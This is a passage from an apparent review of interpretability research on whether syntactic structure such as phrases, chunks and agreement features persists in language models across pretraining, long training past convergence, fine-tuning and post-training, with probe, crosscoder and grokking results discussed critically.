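That 20 components hold about 90% of a circuit's estimated effect is also less striking than it sounds, because by the end of training, keeping 200 connections leaves only 31 to 36 components. If the effect were spread evenly over 33 components, any 20 of them would hold 61%. The fluctuations in faithfulness later in training are more interesting, but showing that the model had stopped using a circuit would require showing that another had replaced it.

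### How a crosscoder follows a feature

Heads and neurons are awkward units for tracking information because one neuron can respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore often break hidden states into features. A sparse autoencoder does this by describing each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. But if each checkpoint has its own dictionary, the features have to be matched across checkpoints afterwards. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) points out that this matching is error-prone because even dictionaries that differ only in their random seed learn partly different features.

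A crosscoder avoids the matching step by learning one dictionary for several checkpoints. *Crosscoding Through Time* applies this method to three families of models with about a billion parameters, using hidden states from the middle layer.

1. Run the same text through every checkpoint c and record the hidden states x_c.
2. Combine them into a single list of feature activations, f = max(0, Σ E_c x_c + b). Each checkpoint has its own encoder matrix E_c, and most activations in f should be zero.
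3. Reconstruct each checkpoint's hidden state from that list, as D_c f + b_c. Column i of the decoder matrix D_c is the direction that feature i has at checkpoint c.
4. Adjust all the matrices to reduce the loss Σ ‖x_c − x̂_c‖² + Σ f_i ‖D_c,i‖, where x̂_c is the reconstruction.

The second term in the loss penalises each active feature in proportion to the length of its decoder column. If a feature doesn't help to reconstruct a checkpoint, training shrinks its column for that checkpoint towards zero. Comparing the lengths therefore shows at which checkpoints a feature is present. If the length is 0.1 at an early checkpoint and 0.9 at a late one, the late checkpoint's share is 0.9/(0.1 + 0.9) = 0.9, and the feature emerged between the two.

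A feature can be present without affecting agreement, so the researchers also estimate how much removing it would shift the model from the correct verb to the wrong one. Relative indirect effect (RelIE) is the absolute value of this effect at one checkpoint divided by the sum of the absolute values at all the checkpoints compared. For example, effects of 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01 at three checkpoints give RelIE values of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

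### Features that emerge, last or fade

The table gives RelIE for some of the features that mattered for agreement in Pythia-1B. The three checkpoints correspond to about step 500, step 2,000 and the end of training.

| What the feature seems to detect | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word ending "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The singular noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
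| Multi-word nouns, especially in scientific text | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Multi-word names and titles | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.77 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Early features tend to detect particular words or word endings, and later ones tend to detect grammatical classes. Part of this shift comes from the model learning the task, since at step 512 it could not yet handle sentences like "The key to the cabinet". The changes after 4 billion tokens are more relevant to persistence, because accuracy had levelled off by then.

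The dictionary has 16,384 features, and the researchers plotted RelIE for up to 100 of those with the largest effects on agreement. Most of the important features were shared between the checkpoints at 4 billion and 286 billion tokens, but some mattered at only one of them. So the features behind agreement kept changing, as the heads did.

The multi-word noun feature is the closest match to the vanishing chunks. It responds to groups such as "pair correlation function", matters around the time the model learns agreement, and has no measurable effect by the end of training. But a feature for multi-word names and titles becomes important later, and the two may overlap. People also labelled each feature by reading the passages that activate it most, which the researchers acknowledge is subjective. Only a comparison with labelled chunks would show whether either feature marks phrases reliably.

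The measure can mislead in two ways. It uses absolute values, so a feature that supports the correct verb at one checkpoint and opposes it equally at another gets 0.5 for both, as if the model had maintained it. It is also relative, so a feature's share at one checkpoint can fall just because its effect grew at another. For example, a feature with an effect of 0.2 at each of two checkpoints has a share of 0.5 at both, but including a third checkpoint where its effect is 0.8 changes the shares to 0.17, 0.17 and 0.67.

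### Does a discontinued feature mean lost information?

A crosscoder can follow a feature through one kind of re-encoding, a rotation of every hidden state, because the later encoder can undo the rotation and the later decoder can apply it. The feature activations, the reconstruction error and the lengths of the decoder columns stay the same, so the feature appears as maintained. A frozen probe would fail after the same rotation. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) proposes using crosscoders in a similar way to follow how features, and the capacity devoted to them, change in models trained on a sequence of tasks.

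Other kinds of re-encoding do make a feature disappear. The model may split one feature into several, merge it into a broader one, or represent the information in a layer that the crosscoder doesn't cover. If the feature for "woman" faded while one for all singular nouns grew, the model would still have the information it needs for agreement.

Something similar seems to happen in BLOOM, a multilingual model. After 6 billion tokens, it had a feature for main verbs in English only, with a RelIE of 0.78 at that checkpoint and 0.07 at the end of training. Features for different languages tended to merge over training. By the end, English, French, Spanish and Portuguese shared more of their ten most important features for number agreement than at the earlier checkpoints, although accuracy had levelled off well before. BLOOM had probably not stopped recognising English verbs.

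The "woman" feature in Pythia-1B is harder to explain, because its share falls to 0.10 and then recovers to 0.34. Another feature may have served the same function while its share was low, or the estimates may be noisy.

Decoder lengths, effects on the task and a newly trained probe give different information about a feature, so combining them would narrow down what happened to it. The table gives possible interpretations of the results at a later checkpoint.

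| Decoder column | Effect on agreement | New probe for the same property | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | Large | Succeeds | The model maintained the feature |
| Long | Near zero | Succeeds | The feature remains, but agreement no longer depends on it |
| Near zero | Near zero | Succeeds | The model encodes the information differently |
| Near zero | Near zero | Fails at this layer, succeeds at another | The information has moved |
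| Near zero | Near zero | Fails at every layer | The information is probably lost |

A probe can nearly always predict word-level properties from the word itself, so the outcome in the last row is realistic mainly for properties that depend on context, such as where a chunk begins.

### Is later structure easier to read?

The chunk-gate network was easiest to interpret early in training, before its chunks disappeared. The agreement circuit in Pythia, by contrast, seems easier to describe in the finished model. At step 2,000, the agreement signal was spread over hundreds of neurons, but by the end of training, a few dozen or fewer accounted for half of it in most runs. *Crosscoding Through Time* also found that early features were generally harder to interpret.

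The trend may not extend to other units or to larger models. Tigges and colleagues measured circuits made of attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks, not individual neurons, and found no consistent change in size over training. Larger models also tended to have larger circuits, with a correlation of 0.72 between model size and the number of components for agreement.

A linear probe reads the whole hidden state, so it can recover a single direction equally well whether 20 neurons write to it or 500. Yao and colleagues found that, in the fully trained Pythia-1B, one direction out of 256 in the output of head L13H7 carried nearly all of that head's effect on agreement. If the same search at step 2,000 also found a single direction in the output of L15H7, the leading head at that point, grammatical number would have been about as easy to read from it as from L13H7 at the end of training.

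## Small models trained long past convergence

The agreement experiments in Pythia-1B left open whether the model finds the subject by phrase structure or by word order. Researchers can separate these possibilities in small models by training them on artificial sentences for which a hierarchical rule and a word-order rule give the same answers, then testing them on sentences for which the answers differ. The models often adopt the hierarchical rule only after a long stretch of training that doesn't improve their ordinary scores, whereas the chunk gate lost its phrases while its scores were still rising.

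### Two rules for asking a question

In the question-formation task, a model must turn a statement such as "The cat does chase the dogs that don't bark" into the question "Does the cat chase the dogs that don't bark?" A linear rule moves the first auxiliary verb to the front. A hierarchical rule moves the auxiliary of the main clause, which requires treating the subject and everything attached to it as one phrase. Both rules move "does" in this sentence, but in "The cat that does sleep doesn't eat", the linear rule moves "does" and the hierarchical rule moves "doesn't".

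| Rule | Auxiliary moved | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | does | Does the cat that sleep doesn't eat? |
| Hierarchical | doesn't | Doesn't the cat that does sleep eat? |

Half of the 100,000 training examples are questions, and both rules produce the correct answer for all of them. In the other half, the model only copies a sentence, and some of these sentences have a clause attached to the subject. The training data therefore includes sentences like the one in the table but never the questions formed from them. The generalisation test consists entirely of such questions. A model that follows the hierarchical rule scores 100%, one that follows the linear rule scores 0%, and one that guesses among the four auxiliaries scores about 25%.

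In a companion task, tense inflection, the model must put sentences like "The cat near the dogs slept" into the present tense. The hierarchical rule gives "sleeps", which agrees with the subject, and the linear rule gives "sleep", which agrees with the nearest noun.

Most studies score only the first word of each question. A high score is good evidence against the linear rule but weaker evidence for nested phrases. The clause after the subject contains only one auxiliary, so a model that skipped one auxiliary after "that" or "who" would also pass.

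### Hierarchical behaviour that arrives late

In *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023) trained transformers with 2 to 10 layers on both tasks, using ten random seeds for each depth. Each run lasted 300,000 steps, or 24 passes through the data. The training loss on questions was flat by about step 10,000, before the first pass ended.

When accuracy on ordinary sentences levelled off, average generalisation accuracy was still below 40% on questions and below 50% on tense. By the end of training, it had risen to about 90% on questions and 80% on tense. The researchers call this structural grokking, after "grokking", the term for when a network starts to generalise long after it has fitted its training data.

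Models of intermediate depth usually succeeded, while the shallowest and deepest ones rarely or never did. All depths reached about the same training loss, so poor optimisation alone doesn't explain the failures. However, Murty and colleagues counted a run as successful if its accuracy ever passed 80%, even if it later fell back.

### Measuring how tree-like a computation is

To find out what distinguished the successful depths, Murty and colleagues measured how closely each model's computation resembled building a sentence up along a tree. If a model did build sentences this way, it would process each phrase much as it would without the words around it. For any group of words, one can therefore compare the vector the model computes within the sentence with the vector it computes for the same words without that context. Adding up the distances between these vectors over all the groups in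 a tree T gives the span contextual invariance of sentence S:

SCI(S, T) = Σ d(vector in context, vector without context)

The distance d is based on cosine similarity. A low total means that the tree's groups are fairly insulated from their surroundings. The method searches for the binary tree T* that best approximates the model's computation, and the tree-structuredness score is

t = average over sentences of [average SCI over possible trees − SCI(S, T*)]

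Suppose that, in the three-word phrase "deeply fried fish", the distance is 0.1 for "deeply fried" and 0.3 for "fried fish". The tree ((deeply fried) fish) contains the first pair and (deeply (fried fish)) contains the second. Their other groups are the same and cancel out. The average over the two trees is 0.2 and the better tree has 0.1, so the score is the difference, 0.1. The subtraction matters because a model that ignored context altogether would have a distance of zero for every group, so all trees would fit it equally well and its score would be zero.

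The score rose during training at every depth Murty and colleagues examined, and it was highest at the depth that generalised best. Weight norms (the overall size of the weights) and attention sparsity (how narrowly heads focus their attention) also rose in all the models, but both were highest in the shallow ones, which never generalised. These measures probably failed to predict generalisation because neither depends on which words the model combines; attention can be sparse but focused on the wrong word, for example. *Grokking as Structural Inference* (2026) proves, for a task unrelated to syntax, that a one-layer transformer can generalise perfectly only if its attention concentrates on the informative positions. Its experiments hold weight norms equal to separate their effect from that of attention.

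The evidence that the tree score predicts generalisation is still limited. Murty and colleagues compared three depths on each of two tasks, so even a score unrelated to generalisation would be highest for the depth that generalised best on both tasks about one time in nine. Comparing successful and failed runs of the same depth would be a stronger test.

They also compared the best-fitting trees with the correct parses. The trees moved closer to the correct parses during training in all the models, including those that never generalised. A network can thus organise its computation roughly along the right phrases and still choose the wrong auxiliary. The models that generalised differed from the others in how strongly their computation followed the tree.

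### Stopping too early, or training on the wrong thing

Petty and Frank, and Mueller and colleagues, reported that transformers fail these tests. Murty and colleagues blame early stopping, and add that some of the earlier models were too shallow or too deep. In *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) instead attribute the different results to the training objective. The earlier studies trained models to produce the output given the input, whereas Murty and colleagues trained theirs to predict every word, including those of the input sentence.

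Ahuja and colleagues compared five training objectives on five tasks, training for equally long with each objective. Nearly all the models mastered the ordinary test sentences, but only those trained to predict every word generalised well on all the tasks. On questions, these models averaged about 75%. The next-best objective, which differed only in leaving out the loss on the input words, averaged 60% in its best configuration, where three of five seeds generalised perfectly.

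Long training alone is therefore not enough. The two explanations are still compatible, because the models that did generalise did so late in training. The loss on the input could matter because predicting a sentence's words rewards knowledge of its grammar, while choosing one auxiliary rewards very little of that knowledge. A recurrent network also learned the hierarchical rule for questions when trained on the full objective, but not when trained only to produce the output.

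### Both rules in one network

The linear rule does not necessarily disappear when the late change occurs. Ahuja and colleagues looked for smaller networks inside their models by switching off attention heads without changing any weights. At step 15,000, a model that scored 30% on the generalisation test contained one set of heads that scored 100% and another that scored 0%, as a network following the linear rule would.

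A linear subnetwork appeared at around step 6,000 and a hierarchical one at around step 9,000, when the full model still scored only 5%. Both remained detectable for most of the rest of training, although the full model increasingly followed the hierarchical rule. A researcher who tested only the model's answers would have dated the hierarchical structure too late and wrongly concluded that the linear rule had disappeared.

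With 48 heads there are so many possible subsets that the search itself might create the behaviour it finds. Two results count against this. The search found nothing in networks with random weights, although that is an easy check to pass because such networks can't do the task at all. More convincingly, when Ahuja and colleagues added 10,000 training examples that only the hierarchical rule could handle, they found no linear subnetwork, even after trying 128 different settings. Adding examples that only the linear rule could handle had the opposite effect. The solutions a network contains therefore depend on which rules fit its training data.

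### Which sentences lead to which rule

Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, varied the data much more systematically, keeping the question examples fixed and changing only the sentences to be copied. They trained models from 50 random seeds on each version. They distinguished centre-embedded sentences, in which a clause separates the subject from its verb ("The cat that the dogs chase does sleep"), from right-branching ones, in which the extra clause comes at the end ("The cat does chase the dogs that don't bark").

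| Share of copied sentences with centre embedding | Typical result on the generalisation test |
|---|---|
| None | About 25%, so neither rule |
| 1% | 0%, the linear rule |
| Intermediate mixtures | Runs unstable, or split between the two rules |
| 99% | Hierarchical rule much less reliable than at 100% |
| 100% | Strong preference for the hierarchical rule |

All the models scored 100% on ordinary questions. None of the 50 seeds learned the hierarchical rule when the training data had no centre-embedded sentences. Qin and colleagues suggest that a model can link subjects and verbs in right-branching sentences using nearby words, but centre embedding separates them with clauses of varying length, so a tree is a more efficient way to track the link. Tense inflection gave similar results. With 5% centre-embedded sentences, most seeds did worse than chance on right-branching test sentences,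 but as the share rose to 50%, most came to succeed on both kinds.

The study measured instability as the average absolute change in generalisation accuracy between consecutive checkpoints, which were 2,000 steps apart. A single rise from 0% to 100% over a full run gives an average of less than one percentage point, while a run whose accuracy keeps rising and falling gives a much higher one.

Every stable question-formation run in these mixtures ended near 100% or near 0%. With 10% right-branching sentences, some stable seeds settled on one rule and some on the other, even though all had the same data and perfect ordinary accuracy. An average such as 75% can therefore come from a set of runs in which hardly any model scores near 75%.

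The unstable runs are the most directly relevant to persistence. On the original question data, hierarchical behaviour fell to 0% in all the runs around the time the training loss converged. In many runs it then rose and fell repeatedly, in some until the end of training. It could appear and disappear without a corresponding change in the loss or ordinary accuracy. Both subnetworks coexist in Ahuja and colleagues' models, so these swings may reflect changes in which one dominates the output, without either being lost. Applying the same subnetwork search to successive checkpoints of an unstable run would test this.

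The variety of sentences mattered as well as their type. When the copied sentences were all centre-embedded but had fewer than 5 distinct syntax trees, training was stable, but the models applied the hierarchical rule only to sentence structures they had seen or close variants. With 5 to 20 trees, many runs were unstable. With at least 50, the models reliably settled on the hierarchical rule. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) also found, outside grammar, that whether models memorise or generalise depends on the diversity of the training data.

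Ahuja and colleagues suggest why training on more varied sentences might favour hierarchical rules. They scored each grammar by adding its log probability, which is higher for simpler grammars, to the log probability it gives the data. For 120 types of sentence, a hierarchical grammar scored higher (−1,006) than a linear one (−1,235), because the linear grammar needed many more rules. For 12 types, both scored lower than a trivial grammar in which any kind of word can follow any other. Transformers trained on the larger set generalised hierarchically, and those trained on the smaller set showed no preference. The evidence comes from only two datasets, and as Qin and colleagues point out, the account doesn't explain why the hierarchical rule arrives late or why results differ between random seeds.

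### Harder tests and a built-in stack

DuSell and Cotterell (2025), in *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks*, cast some doubt on the usual first-word score by also checking the whole question. Their ordinary transformer tended to choose the first word by the hierarchical rule, but it assigned higher probability to complete questions that followed the linear rule than to correct ones. They report that models in earlier work typically get the complete question right 0% of the time. Some models that get the first word right late in training may therefore not have learned a consistent hierarchical rule.

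They also replaced the attention in one layer with a stack, a store from which the last item added is the first removed. Parsers use stacks to track unfinished phrases. The layer learns how much weight to give to adding and removing items without any parse trees. The best version combines many possible sequences of these operations instead of relying on one. Without being trained far past convergence, this model gave correct complete questions an average probability of 32%. It still favored the linear rule for tense inflection.

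Results from either kind of transformer do not settle what the architecture can learn. *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (2026) argues that it is premature to blame the transformer for failures on new sentence structures, since most of the evidence comes from one benchmark and its variants. Qin and colleagues' results support this, because the same architecture learned either rule depending on the training data.

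### How one solution displaces another

The most detailed account of one solution replacing another comes from work on labelling images, so it illustrates a mechanism but is not evidence about phrases. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained models to label a handwritten character after seeing other characters with their labels. A model could copy the label of a matching character, a form of in-context learning, or memorise which label belongs to each character. The models first learned to copy, then gradually stopped copying while the training loss kept falling. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, traced the change in a two-layer model, which ended up using memorised knowledge to choose among the labels in its context. Both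 strategies used the same second-layer heads, but the first-layer heads switched from attending to the previous token to attending to the current one. Once the second layer had formed, replacing it with the final version hardly changed the model's behaviour. The shared layer also helped copying to appear, since a model trained on data that only copying could solve learned slowly unless it was given a finished second layer. The model stopped copying because the slower strategy eventually did better and needed the first layer to work differently. Copying persisted when the matching character was the identical image, which makes copying more accurate.

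### Why the chunk gate went the other way

Stopping training early keeps researchers from seeing the hierarchical rule in these transformers, but it preserves the chunks in Wu and colleagues' network. In both cases, choosing a checkpoint by its task score tends to miss the structure. The table lists some possible reasons for the difference and how far researchers have tested them.

| Possible reason | Small transformers | Chunk-gate network |
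|---|---|---|
| What the training rewards | Tested: changing the data or the objective changes the rule | Tested: continuing to reward the parser's labels keeps the chunks |
| Whether the structure is the simplest account of the data | Partly tested, with grammars for two datasets | Not tested |
| Whether the structure limits what reaches the output | Not tested | Not tested |
| How long training continues | Tested: the hierarchical rule often appears late | Not tested over a comparable number of passes |

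The evidence is strongest for the first reason. A grammar generated the artificial sentences, so the hierarchical rule is correct, and training a model to predict every word rewards it for learning that grammar. Training on headlines, by contrast, does not reward a network for aligning its gate values with chunk boundaries.

Even if chunks limit what the decoder can read, phrases don't necessarily limit a transformer in the same way, because it can treat the subject as a phrase and still attend to each word in it. DuSell and Cotterell suspect a similar limit in their recurrent networks, which failed even the ordinary test, perhaps because a fixed-size state couldn't carry a whole sentence to the output. Ahuja and colleagues' recurrent network learned to form questions, so such a limit presumably depends on the network's size and training.

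Timing may matter too. The chunks vanished within the first pass through the data, when the summaries could still improve a lot. The transformers switched rules when their training loss was almost flat, so they lost little task performance by switching. It is unknown whether a chunk-gate network would regroup its words after 24 passes.

The measurements also differ, since phrase F1 scores one internal variable and the question test scores the model's answers. Training the chunk-gate network on question formation would make the two easier to compare. If the gate kept marking phrases when trained on centre-embedded data but stopped when trained on right-branching data, that would suggest that the loss depends on what the training data rewards. If it marked a boundary at every word in both cases while the network still answered correctly, the gate would be a poor measure of whether the network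 represents phrases.

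## Fine-tuning and post-training

During pretraining, grammar helps a language model predict words. If researchers then fine-tune the model to rate film reviews, the new loss doesn't directly reward it for tracking phrases. The chunk gate lost its phrase structure when trained on a loss of this kind. Most ordinary transformers seem to lose much less, although some lose a lot in their upper layers.

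### What probes read in BERT before and after

In *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT on three tasks: MultiNLI, dependency parsing, and SQuAD (finding the answer to a question in a passage). They trained new probes on each version. The table gives F1 scores for three of the eight properties they tested.

| Model or input to the probe | Phrase type | Type of dependency | Part of speech |
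|---|---|---|---|
| BERT before fine-tuning | 84.35 | 95.45 | 97.53 |
| After MultiNLI | 82.17 | 94.94 | 97.36 |
| After SQuAD | 84.43 | 92.96 | 96.01 |
| After dependency parsing | 88.70 | 95.63 | 97.31 |
| BERT with random weights | 71.47 | 77.26 | 83.92 |
| BERT's input vectors only | 60.22 | 79.88 | 88.54 |

Merchant and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning does not make BERT forget its linguistic knowledge. But fine-tuning on MultiNLI lowered the phrase-type score by 2.18 points, and this drop is probably real, since scores varied by only about 0.7 between fine-tuning runs. Pretraining had raised the score by 12.88 points over a network with random weights, so fine-tuning removed about a sixth of that gain. The phrase-type task is also easier than chunking. The probe is given a group of words and predicts only the type of phrase, so it doesn't test whether the model marks where phrases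 begin and end.

Representational similarity analysis showed where fine-tuning had changed BERT. The analysis computed the cosine similarity between every pair of 5,000 tokens in the original model and in the fine-tuned one, then correlated the two sets of similarities. After fine-tuning on MultiNLI and SQuAD, the changes were mostly in the top layers, and even the second-to-last layer had a correlation of 0.84 after MultiNLI. Fine-tuning on parsing changed the model from about layer 4 or 5 upwards. The measure cannot detect re-encoding that only rotates the hidden states, because rotating them all together leaves every cosine the same.

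Freezing layers during fine-tuning gave similar results. Accuracy on MultiNLI hardly fell as long as the last two layers could change, while parsing required updating more of the network.

Fine-tuning changed BERT's representations of the task's text more than those of Wikipedia sentences. The phrase probe uses sentences from a separate annotated collection, so it may underestimate how much phrase information the model loses on the fine-tuning text.

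### A higher score without more grammar

A probe's accuracy can improve after fine-tuning for reasons that have little to do with grammar. In *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Sentence-level Probing for Linguistic Knowledge*, Mosbach, Khokhlova and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT on several tasks, then trained linear probes to detect whether two neighbouring words in a sentence had been swapped. The table shows the average change in probe accuracy over layers 7 to 12, in percentage points.

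| Fine-tuning task | What the probe reads | BERT | RoBERTa | ALBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether sentences are acceptable | First token | +4.73 | +5.35 | +3.39 |
| | Average of all tokens | +1.45 | +1.74 | +0.66 |
| Judging sentiment | First token | −4.63 | −7.22 | −5.15 |
| | Average of all tokens | −3.24 | −4.87 | −2.73 |

The first token is a special marker, and during fine-tuning the classifier uses only its final hidden state. Training on acceptability made word order much easier to decode from this token but only slightly easier from the average of all the tokens' hidden states, so fine-tuning mostly moved information the model already had into the first token. RoBERTa's attention supports this, because in the last three layers the first token attended to more of the sentence after fine-tuning. Attention changed much less when Mosbach and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa with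 a classifier that used the average instead.

Training on sentiment lowered the scores with both methods. With the original word-prediction output layer put back on top, the fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa both predicted words worse than before fine-tuning, especially after training on sentiment. Replacing the last few fine-tuned layers with the original ones reversed most of this decline, so the changes responsible were mostly near the top.

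But the old output layer is in effect a frozen probe, so it would fail even if fine-tuning had only re-encoded the information. These results therefore don't establish that the information was lost. Mosbach and colleagues say they can't tell whether fine-tuning removed the information or only made it inaccessible to a linear probe. Retraining the output layer while keeping the fine-tuned encoder fixed would help distinguish these possibilities.

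### Chunk labels in three models

In *How transfer learning impacts linguistic knowledge in deep NLP models?*, Durrani, Sajjad and Dalvi (2021) trained linear probes for the CoNLL-2000 chunk labels on every layer of BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, before and after fine-tuning the models on six GLUE tasks. This is the study closest to the chunk gate because it used those labels.

After fine-tuning, BERT mostly kept its linguistic information up to layer 9. In RoBERTa and XLNet, accuracy began to fall around layer 5, and in the worst cases it dropped by more than 35% and 70%, respectively. The best layer of each fine-tuned model stayed within 2% of the original, so the information was still available in lower layers.

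Durrani and colleagues' results fit better with the upper layers losing knowledge while the lower layers kept theirs than with their own interpretation, that knowledge moved to the lower layers. No layer of the fine-tuned RoBERTa and XLNet models reached the original accuracy. The evidence for a move is that, when neurons were ranked by how useful they were to a probe, more of the top neurons for chunking were in the lower layers after fine-tuning. The list of top neurons has a fixed length, though, so lower-layer neurons will fill it whenever upper-layer ones become less useful, even if the lower ones haven't changed.

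*Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place* (2021) found a similar downward shift using description length and attributed it to losses in the final layers. In that study, too, fine-tuning on MultiNLI changed XLNet drastically but mainly affected the top layers of BERT and the related model ELECTRA.

### The size of the fine-tuning task

Durrani and colleagues also compared probes that used only the most useful or the least useful tenth of a model's neurons. With the most useful tenth, accuracy on chunk labels was at least 92.2% in every model after fine-tuning on every task. The table gives accuracy with the least useful tenth, with tasks ordered by training set size.

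| Fine-tuning task | Training examples | BERT | RoBERTa | XLNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 92.3 | 92.5 | 92.3 |
| RTE (entailment) | 2,500 | 92.2 | 88.2 | 84.7 |
| MRPC (paraphrase) | 3,700 | 91.9 | 89.1 | 72.4 |
| STS-B (sentence similarity) | 5,700 | 92.3 | 79.7 | 83.8 |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 67,000 | 91.9 | 60.7 | 39.7 |
| QNLI (questions and answers) | 105,000 | 92.3 | 82.2 | 33.3 |
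| MultiNLI (entailment) | 393,000 | 91.3 | 82.1 | 44.5 |

Before fine-tuning, chunk information was so widespread that almost any thousand neurons were enough to recover it. After fine-tuning, it was still widespread in BERT but much less so in the other two models. Information about a structure can therefore become less redundant while the accuracy of the best available probe hardly drops.

In the layer-by-layer results, the upper layers kept linguistic information after fine-tuning on RTE, MRPC and STS-B but lost it after fine-tuning on SST-2, QNLI and MultiNLI. Durrani and colleagues suggest that the first three tasks depend more on linguistic knowledge, but those tasks also have the smallest training sets. If size made no difference, there would be a one in twenty chance that the three tasks that kept the information were also the three smallest. All the models used the same fine-tuning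 settings, so larger training sets presumably meant more training steps. The upper layers may have kept their chunk information on the small tasks mainly because training stopped sooner.

If this alternative is right, linguistic structure appears stable partly because fine-tuning is short. Training on every task for the same number of steps and probing at several checkpoints would test this. The three main BERT-era studies probed only before and after fine-tuning, so they also would not detect a structure that improved at first and then declined.

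### Overwriting, re-encoding or neglect

One reason fine-tuning might affect the upper layers most, according to Merchant and colleagues, is that gradients tend to weaken as they pass down through the network, so the layers closest to the loss change more.

Another possible reason is that a sentence classifier reads the final state of only one token. The final states of "cat" and "fish" do not affect its answer, so the loss does not favor either keeping or removing chunk information there. However, all tokens share the last layer's weights, which change to suit the token the classifier reads. These changes could degrade chunk information in the other tokens as a side effect.

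The size of the drop in XLNet fits this explanation. Losing 70% leaves an accuracy of around 30% or less, whereas BERT's input vectors alone gave an F1 of 88.54 for parts of speech. It would therefore probably have been hard for a linear probe to recover even the word at each position from the damaged layers, which is a much broader change than losing phrases. The results for BERT fit less well. The output in SQuAD depends on every token's final state, so the explanation predicts a smaller decline after SQuAD than after MultiNLI. Phrase type showed this pattern, but parts of speech and dependencies declined more after SQuAD.

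A drop in probe scores in the upper layers could also mean that fine-tuning re-encoded the information in a form the old probes can't read. *Quantifying the Contextualization of Word Representations with Semantic Class Probing* (2020) tested for this by using both old and newly trained probes to predict a word's semantic class from fine-tuned BERT. Fine-tuning BERT to tag parts of speech lowered the new probe's score at layer 11 by 0.100, to 0.735, so the classes had become harder to recover even with a retrained probe. Scores in the top layers fell further with the old probes, so re-encoding probably caused some of that drop.

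Repeating this comparison with chunk labels and both linear and non-linear probes would show which explanation applies at each layer. If fine-tuning re-encoded the chunks, only the old probe should fail. If it made them harder to extract, a new linear probe should also fail, but a non-linear one should succeed. If it overwrote them, even the non-linear probe should do no better than it does on the input vectors.

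The model could still be using phrases even if fine-tuning had overwritten phrase structure in its upper layers. It might use them in the lower layers to compute the meaning of "not very good", then keep only the sentiment. Removing the chunk directions at layer 5 and measuring accuracy on the task would test this.

Durrani and colleagues tried a cruder intervention, removing whole layers. RoBERTa's accuracy on sentiment was 92.2% with all its layers, 92.0% without the top six, and 83.7% without the bottom six. They attribute the larger drop to the loss of linguistic knowledge in the lower layers. But removing those layers also gives the remaining ones input unlike what they received in pretraining, which could lower accuracy as much. The result for the top layers is more informative, because if RoBERTa can do almost as well without them, losing chunk information there need not matter much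 for the task.

### Instruction-tuned models

Developers now usually turn a pretrained, or base, model into an assistant through post-training. They train it on examples of instructions and good responses, and often then use reinforcement learning. Li and Subramani's study of inflection and lemmas included six pairs of base and post-trained models. The table gives the accuracy of linear probes on each model's last layer for English.

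| Model | Inflection, base | Inflection, post-trained | Lemma, base | Lemma, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.948 | 0.960 | 0.728 | 0.752 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.962 | 0.967 | 0.749 | 0.783 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.965 | 0.961 | 0.763 | 0.757 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.953 | 0.954 | 0.772 | 0.789 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.930 | 0.914 | 0.599 | 0.654 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.958 | 0.957 | 0.781 | 0.781 |

Inflection accuracy differed by less than 0.02 within every pair, here and at the four other depths listed. The upper layers therefore showed no losses comparable to those in XLNet. Lemma accuracy at the last layer rose slightly in four of the six pairs, so post-training doesn't seem to have simply continued the tendency for lemma accuracy to fall during pretraining.

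OLMo-2-7B's post-training ended with reinforcement learning, and its inflection accuracy differed by at most 0.004 between the base and final models at any of the five depths. This suggests that reinforcement learning can leave information about inflection readable, but the comparison doesn't separate its effect from that of the earlier post-training steps.

*Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* (He, Nie and colleagues, 2024) came closer to testing syntax. It compared base and chat versions of Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B and Qwen-7B on pairs of sentences such as "Mice are hurting a waiter" and "Mice was hurting a waiter". One test asked the model which sentence was better. Another trained a probe on the hidden state of each sentence's last token to tell acceptable sentences from unacceptable ones.

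Instruction tuning significantly improved the models' answers about grammatical form but did not significantly change the probe scores. He et al. conclude that it improves performance without changing the underlying competence much, meaning that the model gets better at reporting a distinction its hidden states already contained.

This is plausible, but the probe scores are weak evidence that nothing changed. Average scores on syntax were about 97%, which leaves little room for improvement, and a test on three pairs of models could easily miss a small decline. The probe also learns from labelled examples, whereas the prompted model gets only a question, which partly explains the large gap between them (97% against 56.1% on syntax). He and colleagues corrected for memorisation by training the same probe on a random vector for each sentence. That control can't detect whether the probe relies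 on words that give away the answer, because random vectors contain no information about the words.

Neither set of comparisons tests phrase structure directly. Inflection is mostly a property of single words, and a probe can often detect an ungrammatical sentence without identifying its phrases. A straightforward next step would be to run the CoNLL-2000 chunk probe on the same pairs of models.

### Why the gate lost its chunks

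These results are compatible with the collapse of the chunk gate. Fine-tuning can add sentiment information to BERT's hidden states without erasing chunk information, because the classifier doesn't have to use everything in them. The gate is a single value that controls what reaches the decoder, so it can't hold extra information that the decoder ignores.

The length of training also differed. Mosbach and colleagues fine-tuned on sentiment for about 2,100 steps, one pass through 67,000 examples in batches of 32. The gate's chunks peaked only after a few thousand steps, so fine-tuning might have seemed to improve them if it had stopped that early.

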